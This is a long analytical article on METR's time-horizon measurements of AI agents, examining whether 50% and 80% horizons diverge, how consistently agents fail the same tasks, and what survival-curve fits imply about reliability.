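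The same update included work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models had to design new evaluations for AI. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. A capability limit would produce this result, but so would a low success rate combined with demanding judges. In either case, a week-long horizon on tasks that a program can grade doesn't carry over to tasks like this one.

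### Are the 50% and 80% horizons moving apart?

In METR's figures, the 50% horizon has grown faster than the 80% horizon. If failures had become rarer by the same factor on all tasks, the two would have grown at the same rate. The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's results from August 2025. o3's 50% horizon was 4.6 times its 80% horizon (92 minutes against 20), and GPT-5's was 5.5 times (137 minutes against 25).

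The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was wider again for the next models. In a comment on Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), METR's Thomas Kwa put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 42 minutes, less than a seventh of its 50% horizon. Figures in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by METR's Alexander Barry, imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. Between these two models, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4, from roughly 5 hours to 12, while the 80% horizon grew by a factor of at most 1.7. The true growth at 80% was probably smaller, because the 42-minute figure predates METR's March correction of an error that had made 80% horizons too short.

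With these numbers, METR's formula gives a rise from about 31% to 46% in the chance of completing a 16-hour task, but only from 76% to 81% for a one-hour task. Someone who gives agents day-long jobs and doesn't mind throwing away about half the results would see a big improvement, but someone who gives them one-hour jobs would still have to fix or redo nearly one in five.

A real widening would count against the simplest version of the idea that models are only failing less often. We would expect roughly this result if Opus 4.6 had overcome some obstacle that is common in long tasks and rare in short ones, while its everyday mistakes stayed about as frequent. But it wouldn't prove that a limit had gone, because failure on long tasks may never have been certain, only more common than it is now.

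Barry's task-by-task results show signs of both removed limits and less frequent failure. The table lists six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not complete every time. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one task and from 0% to 83% on another. On three others it rose from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100%, and neither model ever solved the sixth. The two gains from zero look like removed limits, but Opus 4.5 might have solved those tasks occasionally if given more attempts. METR typically makes only six to eight attempts, and a model with a 30% chance of success would fail eight in a row about 6% of the time.

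These few tasks also have a large effect on the headline figure. When Barry left out all the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. If Opus 4.5 was among those models, Opus 4.6's horizon was roughly 1.4 times as long as Opus 4.5's on the private tasks, compared with 2.4 times on the full suite. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of the public tasks contain, and Barry doesn't suspect that it had memorised the answers.

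### Why the gap may not be real

METR reads both horizons off a single curve with two adjustable numbers. As METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) points out in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks. The extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length.

Mistakes on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. The formula predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a person a few seconds or minutes, but models occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of tasks and the model succeeds on 90%, the fitted curve has to become much shallower. To test the effect, Barry changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though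 the altered record was strictly better. Some of the apparent gap between the two horizons therefore comes from occasional failures on easy tasks, which have little to do with the model's ability on 12-hour tasks.

The error that METR corrected in March worked in the same direction. METR's software had penalized steep curves, which made every model's curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally lengthened 80% horizons.

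Barry then tried several other curves, testing each by hiding a family of related tasks and predicting the results on it. The best predictions came from a version that gives every model the same β, which makes the two horizons grow by the same factor, so the gap cannot widen. That version puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at a little over 8 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over an hour and a half. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 ways of scoring the predictions, and the shared β predicted best on 11 of them. The case for a widening gap depends entirely on differences in steepness between models. These results suggest that METR has too little data to measure those differences, though they don't prove that all the curves are equally steep.

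The intervals in the table support the same conclusion. The interval for Opus 4.5 extends to about 12 hours and the one for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3, so they overlap widely. Kwa wrote of an earlier estimate for Opus 4.5 that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because both attempt the same tasks, but hardly precise enough to settle whether one horizon grew 2.4 times and the other 1.7 times.

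METR holds that the 50% and 80% horizons show very similar long-run trends, and that horizons at higher success rates probably do too. That seems the better reading of the evidence so far. Similar trends are consistent with models failing less often in general, but they could also appear if models kept overcoming limits in tasks of every length.

### Does a 50% measure say anything about reliability?

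The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects that a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability. Kwa largely agrees about what users need. Some jobs are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a horizon of a given length doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter job.

The answer from METR's side is that if the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same pace, a rising 50% horizon shows that models are becoming more reliable at tasks of any fixed length, whatever their current level of reliability. The 80% horizon reaches a given length later than the 50% horizon. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a 50% horizon of an hour, and a year later, in February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. So it took about a year for the best model to go from completing half of one-hour tasks to completing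 four in five.

The gap from there to 99% is much larger, and METR has good reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, because a narrow set might miss the kind of task the agent fails. The marking would also have to be almost perfect. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a flawless model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

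Extending the existing curves doesn't give a reliable 99% horizon. For Opus 4.6, METR's usual fit gives about 20 seconds, and the fit with the shared β gives about two minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, and the sixfold difference between them comes entirely from the choice of curve. The model's 50% horizon differs by less than half between the same two fits.

The measured horizon also depends on whose tasks are used. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the 80% horizon extrapolated from METR's data is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own internal work.

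### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR charts task length on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space, which suggests that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is as big an advance as going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Its curve is based on the same assumption, since each doubling of the time a task takes a human lowers a model's odds of success by the same factor.

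Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's results for 26 models. They used a method from exam marking that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, based on which models solved which tasks. They then plotted difficulty against the time each task takes a person, and fitted a line whose slope could change. Difficulty rose fairly steadily at most task lengths, but on average it hardly rose between tasks that take a person about 2 minutes and those that take 30.

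A slight improvement on this flat stretch adds a lot to a model's time horizon, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Small improvements may therefore account for part of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025. All-or-nothing marking can create the same kind of illusion, but here the unit of measurement causes it.

The bent line predicted results on hidden groups of tasks better than the straight one by all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's scores. Most of the gain was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models the two lines give nearly the same answer, so the finding doesn't change the comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It could matter for longer tasks, because METR's old data stop at 30 hours and difficulty may not keep rising steadily after that. If difficulty levels off again between a day and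 a week, a modest improvement in a model would lengthen its horizon greatly, while if difficulty rises steeply there, even a large improvement would lengthen it only a little.

Their ability scores, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly. The steady rise on METR's chart therefore probably reflects a real increase, even if hours are a slightly misleading unit for it.

Nguyen and Fithian assume that one ability score is enough to describe each coding model. When that score goes up, the odds of success go up by the same factor on every task, so their method cannot represent a coding model overcoming one obstacle but not others. The method predicts well, which is modest evidence that coding models have been improving on all kinds of tasks. The evidence is only modest because Nguyen and Fithian did not set out to test their assumption.

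### How hard is a one-hour task?

Two tasks that take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Moss argued in February 2026 that this makes "80% horizon" ambiguous. What Moss calls the *typical* horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which the model would complete 80% of randomly picked tasks of that length, and Moss considers it the one that matters in practice.

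The marginal horizon is shorter because a success rate of 80% falls more on hard tasks than it rises on easy ones. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks of average difficulty, and its odds of success are nine times as high on easier tasks and one-ninth as high on harder ones. It then completes 97% of the easier tasks and 31% of the harder ones. If each group makes up a third of one-hour tasks, the model completes 69% overall, so its marginal 80% horizon must be less than an hour. At 50%, the rise and fall are equal, so the two definitions agree.

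In Moss's analysis, the newest model had a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5 or 6 minutes. METR's figure for Opus 4.5, which Kwa took to be the same model, was 42 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was reporting something close to the typical horizon and overstating what models can do by roughly a factor of ten.

Kwa and Barry both replied that METR's figure is closer to the marginal horizon than to the typical one. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so differences in difficulty already flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon. Moss withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but doubted that its method gives the marginal one either, because METR never explicitly averages over tasks of different difficulty.

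Barry had a likely explanation for Moss's very short horizons. Many tasks have only an estimated human time, and the estimates can be badly wrong. A four-hour task mislabeled as one hour will look like an unusually hard one-hour task. Moss's analysis counts such errors as differences in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. Barry's own similar model, which treated timed and estimated tasks separately, gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

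Kwa and Barry have the better argument on this point. Barry's later work found that an individual timing can easily be off by a factor of two or three, and that correcting for this noise tends to lengthen the 80% horizon. METR's 80% figures are therefore more likely to be somewhat too short than ten times too long. But Moss is right that the public data can't distinguish a hard task from a mislabelled one, because they give one average time per task. Any estimate of an 80% horizon therefore depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions about the labels.

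## Do agents fail at random, or on the same tasks every time?

METR calculates time horizons from average success rates, and two different agents can have the same average. Suppose agent A completes each task 80% of the time, while agent B always completes four tasks in five and never completes the fifth. Both average 80%. With eight attempts at each task, A will almost certainly complete every task at least once, so its pass@8 is close to 100%. But its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, is only 0.8^8, or about 17%. B scores 80% on both measures because it gets the same result on a task every time.

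A can do every task, but it fails too often. If a job fails, the user can run it again with an 80% chance of success. B's failures look like capability limits, and rerunning a failed job costs money but never succeeds. The chance that a rerun succeeds after a failure is therefore a convenient way to compare real agents with these two. If p is an agent's success rate on a task, that chance is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks, divided by the average of 1 − p.

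### How often repeated runs agree

Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its estimated 50% horizon at the time, which take a person 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of these tasks in every run, another third in none, and the rest in only some. If its chance of success had been even on every task, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks, not two-thirds. If it solved the mixed tasks about half the time, a rerun after a failure would have succeeded roughly one time in six.

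The same pattern appears across METR's whole suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a person, so mixed results were less than half as common as expected. The expected figure is already high because many tasks are so much shorter or longer than a given model's horizon that the result is nearly certain. The most likely explanation for the gap is that tasks of the same human length differ a lot in difficulty for a model, as Moss argued.

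Runs could also agree because they shared some circumstance, such as a server fault that spoiled a whole batch. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no clear difference. But this was a weak check, because in simulations with a modest extra correlation of 0.1 within batches, it detected the correlation at most 13% of the time.

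Alfredo Merlet Echavarría used METR's data to estimate how much the horizon shrinks if an agent must succeed in four out of four runs. According to Zhao, requiring four successes instead of one shortened the 50% horizon by an average factor of 2.33 in METR's older suite and 2.39 in the newer one. Either factor would reduce a 12-hour horizon to about five hours.

An agent like B would have the same horizon in both cases. But if all tasks of a given length were equally hard, an agent would need an 84% success rate per run to have an even chance of succeeding in all four runs. Under METR's formula, that would make the horizon about 5 times shorter if β is 1 and 16 times shorter if β is 0.6. The measured ratio is well below either figure, so many failures must be repeats on the same tasks.

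An older result from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, also falls between the two extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites GPT-4o's success rate on the benchmark's retail tasks as 61% in a single run and 25% for all eight runs. The eight-run figure would have been 2% if GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed on every task, and 61% if it had always failed the same tasks. Khanal and colleagues also ran ten open models three times each on 396 tasks of their own. They again found that the rate of success on every run differed systematically from the rate expected if every task were equally likely to succeed.

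### Are newer models more consistent, or only more accurate?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require an assistant to browse the web and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Neither is a coding benchmark. Each model attempted each task five times, and where possible the team switched off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its next token. Agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another run, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The team suggests this is because large models have more ways to approach a problem.

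According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. On τ-bench, the newest models have become slightly more reliable. The reliability score is an average of consistency, robustness to changes in the task, and how well agents judge their own answers. Consistency depends partly on whether the agent took similar steps and used similar amounts of computing each time, which matters little to a programmer who only wants working code. Most models were also close to the maximum score for coping with faulty tools, so that part of the average had little room to rise.

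Outcome consistency is the part relevant to agents A and B. It is the (2p − 1)² measure described earlier, averaged over tasks. In the first version of the study, a mistake in the formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. The 30% to 75% reported in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the team's own summary, was therefore the share of tasks on which a model's runs all agreed. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87.

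These scores are hard to interpret without the success rate, because an agent that fails nearly everything is also very consistent. The table shows four agents from Princeton's leaderboard. The third column is calculated from the first two, with a correction because five runs slightly understate how much results vary.

| Success rate | Outcome consistency | Chance that a rerun succeeds after a failure | The same chance if all tasks were equally hard |
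|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 8% | 17% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 28% | 50% |
| 71.1% | 0.71 | 31% | 71% |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 23% | 80% |

The last agent has the same overall success rate as A and B but behaves much more like B. When it fails a task, another attempt at that task also fails about three times out of four. It is still unreliable for someone who needs the same task to work every time, as the Princeton team says, but most of its failures are not due to chance.

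The four most accurate agents on the leaderboard have outcome consistency scores of 0.81 to 0.87, and no other agent scores above 0.80. This is an improvement for users, but consistency has to rise as an agent approaches 100% success. If these four agents reran a task they had failed, they would succeed 19% to 28% of the time, compared with 18% to 28% for agents that solve about half of the tasks. The more accurate agents have fewer random failures and fewer repeated ones, in roughly the same proportions as the less accurate agents. Accuracy has risen steadily with release date, so newer models can probably do some tasks that older ones always failed and succeed more reliably on others.

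Zhao's analysis of METR's software tasks weakly suggests that models with longer horizons fail more consistently on the same tasks. Requiring four successes shortens the horizon by a factor of about 2.5 for all 20 models, by a typical estimate, but by about 2.0 for the ten models in the newer suite with horizons of at least 100 minutes. Zhao declines to interpret the trend, because it may only reflect how the lengths of METR's tasks compare with each model's horizon.

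Repeated failures on the same tasks would do less harm if agents could tell which tasks those were. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, and calculated how often it rated a success higher than a failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The agent with 80% accuracy scored 0.54, and the best of the 15 scored 0.75. On GAIA, this ability has not noticeably improved in newer models. A user of an agent like B therefore can't rely on it to flag the fifth of its tasks that a person needs to do.

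### Longer runs fail more randomly

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They sampled a model's answer to each question at least 30 times and split the model's error into two parts. *Bias* is the error in the model's average answer, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average.

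If a model passes a test with probability p, its average error on that test is 1 − p. This error is the sum of a consistent part, (1 − p)², and a random part, p(1 − p). The random share of the error, which the paper calls *error-incoherence*, is therefore p, the chance that a rerun succeeds after a failure.

On SWE-bench, one of their benchmarks, the researchers recorded which of a task's tests each run passed. They used three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. For all three, a larger share of the error was random on tasks that took more actions. Harder tasks tend to take more actions, so the researchers also compared long and short runs of the same task. The longer runs scored about as well, but their errors were more random. So these models behaved more like A on longer jobs, though unusually long runs may be a sign of erratic behaviour rather than its cause.

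Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions to see how the mix of random and consistent errors changes as models improve. Larger models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining mistakes were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the consistent part of the error shrank faster than the random part, so the remaining mistakes were, if anything, more random, although that trend was noisy.

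This could happen if larger models go from never answering a hard question correctly, to answering it some of the time, to answering it reliably. That would explain why a new model can overcome a limit and still seem unreliable at a task it has just learned. Coding agents may not follow the same path, since the models here answered single questions without tools.

Repeated attempts reduce only the random part of the error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a science set and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Doubling the group size halved the random error and left the consistent error unchanged. A programmer can't average 32 versions of a program, but can run an agent several times and keep a version that passes the tests. With good enough tests, three attempts would raise agent A's success rate from 80% to 99%, while agent B's would stay at 80%.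 Retrying is harder when the agent's actions affect the outside world, because it may be impossible to restore the original state.

### What a task that always fails can show

An agent may fail every run of a task it can sometimes do. The table shows how often this would happen with the number of runs METR typically uses, the minimum Hägele and colleagues used, and the 64 attempts in some studies mentioned earlier.

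| True success rate | All 6 runs fail | All 30 runs fail | All 64 runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 5% | 74% | 21% | 4% |
| 1% | 94% | 74% | 53% |

An agent with a true success rate of 5% on a task would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. The same uncertainty applies to tasks that an agent has solved in every run, because an agent that fails a task 5% of the time will still pass six runs in a row 74% of the time.

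GPT-5's three equal groups could therefore arise even if none of the tasks were impossible for it. Suppose its success rate varied continuously from task to task, with many rates close to zero, many close to 100%, and none exactly at either end. A beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.21 has this shape, and over six runs it would produce about the same three thirds. The share of tasks never solved would then fall from a third to a fifth after 64 runs, and to about a ninth after 1,000. If a third of the tasks were impossible for GPT-5, that share would stay at a third however many runs METR did.

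To most users, an agent that completes a task 1% of the time is as useless as one that can't do it at all, but only the first can become dependable just by making fewer mistakes.

An agent can also fail a task every time because of random errors. Suppose a task has ten hidden tests, and each attempt fails exactly one of them, chosen at random. An all-or-nothing score would count every attempt as a failure. But by Hägele and colleagues' measure, 90% of the error would be random, because each test would pass nine times out of ten. Checking which tests fail can therefore show whether an agent keeps failing at the same point or at different ones.

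Other repeated failures come from faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the agents' accuracy significantly but did not reliably make them more consistent. That makes sense, since an agent that always answers correctly will consistently fail a task whose answer key is wrong.

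The harness can have the same effect. The Princeton team found that agents had failed every GAIA task involving an Excel spreadsheet because its harness was missing a software component. Some successes were also misleading, because agents had found copies of the answers online. The team has since fixed the spreadsheet problem and blocked the common sites that host the answers.

Rerunning a task with the same instructions also tests only one wording. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded the GAIA questions without changing their meaning, several models did markedly worse. An agent that fails a task every time might therefore complete it if the instructions were reworded.

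Ambiguous instructions can make an agent fail a task every time or fail it at random. Suppose a request has two sensible readings and the hidden tests accept only one. An agent that always chooses the other reading will fail every time, while an agent that picks a reading at random will pass about half the time, even if it writes perfect code for both.

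## Has the failure curve changed shape, or only moved?

An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If newer models only make fewer mistakes, the curve of success against task length should move towards longer tasks but keep its shape. Overcoming a limit should normally change the shape. Several people have looked for such a change in METR's data using survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail.

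A survival curve, S(t), gives the share of a group that has not yet failed at time t. For a coding agent, t is how long a task takes a human, and S(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task of that length. The hazard rate is the chance of failing next, given no failure so far. It rises with time for a car part that wears out and falls for a newborn baby, whose risk of dying is highest in the first days.

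### A half-life for agents

In May 2025, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the simplest possible curve in Forethought's paper on half-lives. If the hazard rate is constant, success declines in the same way as radioactivity:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the 50% horizon, which is also the agent's half-life. An agent with a 12-hour half-life completes half of 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks.

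Ord's explanation was that a long job fails if any one part of it fails. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing each day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

A constant hazard rate makes the 80% horizon 32% as long as the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. METR's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, and Ord considered the difference from 32% to be within the margin of error. METR had also found that the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212 days. A hazard rate that halved every seven months would produce that result.

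The half-life model fitted people less well. On METR's tasks, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A half-life of 1.5 hours would give only 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the length doubles, but under the model the rate should be squared.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

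### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Gus Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's Paradox and the Future of AI Agents*, started from a puzzle about cancer. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better error correction. Hamilton wondered whether larger models show anything similar, and fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which lets the risk change during a task:

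S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ sets how far the curve reaches, and the shape k sets how the risk changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rate rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. With k at 0.6, the hazard rate after an hour is about a fifth of what it was after the first minute.

Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and for people. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The human value fits the results Ord had noticed, since a person with this k who completes half of 1.5-hour tasks would complete 22% of 12-hour tasks. Larger models had lower error rates, but k showed no relation to model size.

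Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well, but k was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord put the typical value of k at about 0.6 and noted that it had changed little over the years and that the growth in time horizons had come from λ.

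This looks like direct evidence that newer models fail in the same way as older ones, only later. In the Weibull formula, λ appears only in the ratio t/λ, so doubling it doubles the task length at every success rate without changing the curve's shape. It also lowers the hazard rate (failures per minute) by the same proportion at every point in the task, about a third when k is 0.6. If newer models had overcome something that used to stop them late in long tasks, the hazard rate should have fallen most at that late stage, and k should have fallen too.

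Hamilton reached a similar view. More capable models made fewer errors, but their risk of failure didn't fall as steeply during a task as people's seemed to. By February, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same λ as people but still a higher k. Ord pointed out that if two curves have the same 50% horizon, the one with the higher k is worse on very long tasks but better on very short ones.

### How much the shape matters at 99%

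The shape matters most to someone who needs an agent to succeed nearly every time. Suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. On a Weibull curve, its horizon at success rate s is

12 hours × (log₂(1/s))^(1/k)

For a 99% success rate, log₂(1/s) is 0.0145. If k is 1, the agent's 99% horizon is 0.0145 × 12 hours, or about 10 minutes. If k is 0.6, the exponent is 1.67 and the 99% horizon is about 37 seconds.

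The table compares these two curves with METR's log-logistic formula, with β set to 1. Zhao's analysis gives values close to 1 for the best models of 2025 on METR's older tasks.

| Success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull with k = 0.6 | Log-logistic with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 31 minutes | 1 h 20 min |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 3 hours |
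| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 10% | 40 hours | 89 hours | 108 hours |

In this example, the log-logistic curve's 99% horizon is about 12 times as long as the Weibull curve's. For the curves that Hamilton fitted, Ord put the difference at a factor of 20. METR's data give little reason to prefer either curve. In Hamilton's comparison, each fitted seven models better than the other did, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. Ord leaned towards the Weibull curve as more plausible a priori, but thought the bigger lesson might be that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimated that distinguishing the curves at still higher success rates would take well over 10,000 tasks.

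Neither curve can be taken literally at this end. A person with a 12-hour horizon and a k of 0.37 would have a 99% horizon of about half a second. This may be partly because people often failed METR's tasks for irrelevant reasons, as METR's Thomas Kwa reports, and such failures on short tasks flatten the curve. METR's Alexander Barry also tried a version of its formula that caps every agent's success rate at 99.5%, based on research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Under that cap, nobody has a 99.9% horizon.

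### Has the shape really stayed the same?

Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k than other models, closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. Hamilton's fit gave it about the same k as other models, which puzzled Ord, who thought there might be too little data on any one model.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, argues that the shape has been changing. It uses METR's fitted curves to find the task length at which people start to succeed more often than a given model. GPT-5, for example, did better than METR's human testers on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. The models' curves had gradually flattened toward the human one, and Opus 4.5's was almost exactly as flat, so the two curves cross only at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

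The post's author warned against reading much into that number, because the crossing point would have been 36 minutes if better-motivated people had done about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. A commenter also disputed the trend, using the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which is larger for flatter curves. This ratio was 5.5 for GPT-4 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released more than two and a half years later. It fluctuated between 4.3 and 6.8 for the OpenAI models in between.

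The author replied that OpenAI's models did show a statistically significant trend, but conceded that the trend across all companies became significant only with Opus 4.5. That model's ratio was 10.6 on METR's older tasks but below 8 on the newer ones, so a trend that depends on that model is weak evidence.

METR's tests of how well different curves predict hidden results are a better guide. The best predictions came from giving every model the same slope, β. Barry arrived at that version by pulling the models' slopes towards a common value and finding that predictions improved the harder he pulled. Any differences in shape between models are therefore too small or too irregular to help with prediction.

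Nguyen and Fithian found that the curve's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises, stays at the same task lengths for every model instead of moving to longer tasks as models improve. The curve therefore changes shape slightly when plotted against the time tasks take humans, but not when plotted against difficulty.

The flat stretch is also hard to explain as a change in risk during a task, because agents would have to fail in the first two minutes, hardly ever fail in the next 28, and then start failing again.

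### How constant risk can look like falling risk

The survival curves compare different tasks of different lengths. METR doesn't check whether an agent is on course five minutes into a task and again at fifty minutes. So even a perfectly measured curve would combine how the risk of failure changes during a task with how tasks differ from one another.

This can be misleading. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a half-life of 32 hours on easy tasks and 2 hours on hard ones, and its hazard rate stays constant during each task.

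| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 8 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 16 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |

The risk of failure is constant within every task, although the last column makes the agent appear to become safer as it works. The overall failure rate falls from 27% in the first two hours to 20% in the next two and 7% between the eighth hour and the tenth. This happens because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half of the tasks, so the overall rate approaches the low rate for easy tasks.

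Ord had already raised this problem in a footnote to Forethought's 2025 paper. He wrote that some tasks are probably easier than others per unit of time, and that averaging over them would make the hazard rate appear to decline even if it were constant for every task. The 2026 post accepted a declining hazard rate without returning to this point.

METR's tasks differ enough in difficulty for the problem to matter. Moss noted in the comments on his analysis that a sizeable share of them are as hard for models as typical tasks that take people 22 times as long. Some of that spread comes from wrong estimates of how long the tasks take people, but those errors also flatten the curve.

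Zhao worked out which patterns of risk within a task could produce a given failure curve. The paper uses κ for the shape of the fitted Weibull curve and k for how risk changes within a task. If task difficulty can vary in any way, a curve with a given κ can result from any k equal to or greater than κ. A fitted κ of 0.6 therefore rules out only values of k below 0.6, where risk would fall more steeply. Risk could still fall during a task (k = 0.6), stay constant (k = 1) or rise (k = 2).

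METR's formula has the same property. If β is 1 or less, a mix of tasks, each with its own constant hazard rate, can reproduce the curve exactly. Zhao also simulated an agent whose hazard rate was constant within every task, and the usual Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord found persuasive.

The failure rate per minute declines across METR's tasks, as Hamilton and Ord reported. But this is no reason to think an agent two hours into a job is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

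### What a second run reveals

Running each task twice provides some of the missing information. Suppose that an agent's chance of completing a task is

exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where Z is higher for harder tasks and s is a fixed scale. If two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of this, which puts a 2 in front of Z. Making the task 2^(1/k) times as long has the same effect, because raising 2^(1/k) to the power k gives 2. This is true for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over easy and hard tasks:

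pass^2 at length t = single-run success at length 2^(1/k) × t

With task length on a log scale, the pass^2 curve is the single-run curve shifted 1/k doublings towards shorter tasks.

If the risk of failure stays constant during a task, completing two four-hour tasks is as hard as completing one eight-hour task. If the risk rises, two four-hour tasks are easier, because the second starts again at the lower early risk. With k at 2, they are as hard as one task of about 5 hours 40 minutes. If the risk falls, two four-hour tasks are harder, because the second repeats the risky early stage. With k at 0.6, they are as hard as one task of nearly 13 hours.

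GPT-5's results give a rough estimate of k for real agents. It always solved about a third of METR's tasks near its 50% horizon and never solved another third. If it solved the rest half the time, two runs on the same task would both succeed about 42% of the time. With β at 1, the formula predicts 33% if risk is constant and 41% if k is 2, which suggests that k is about 2 for GPT-5.

A high k means that agents keep failing the same tasks. For a given single-run curve, the more often repeated runs agree, the closer pass^2 is to the single-run success rate and the higher k must be. If runs always agreed, the two curves would coincide and k would be infinite. As found earlier, requiring four successes shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4, which implies a k of about 1.6.

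### Zhao's results

Zhao applied this method to METR's two public sets of results, which come from its older and newer task suites and partly overlap. For each model with enough data, Zhao estimated 1/k and its 95% interval. The risk of failure falls during a task if 1/k is above 1 and rises if it is below 1.

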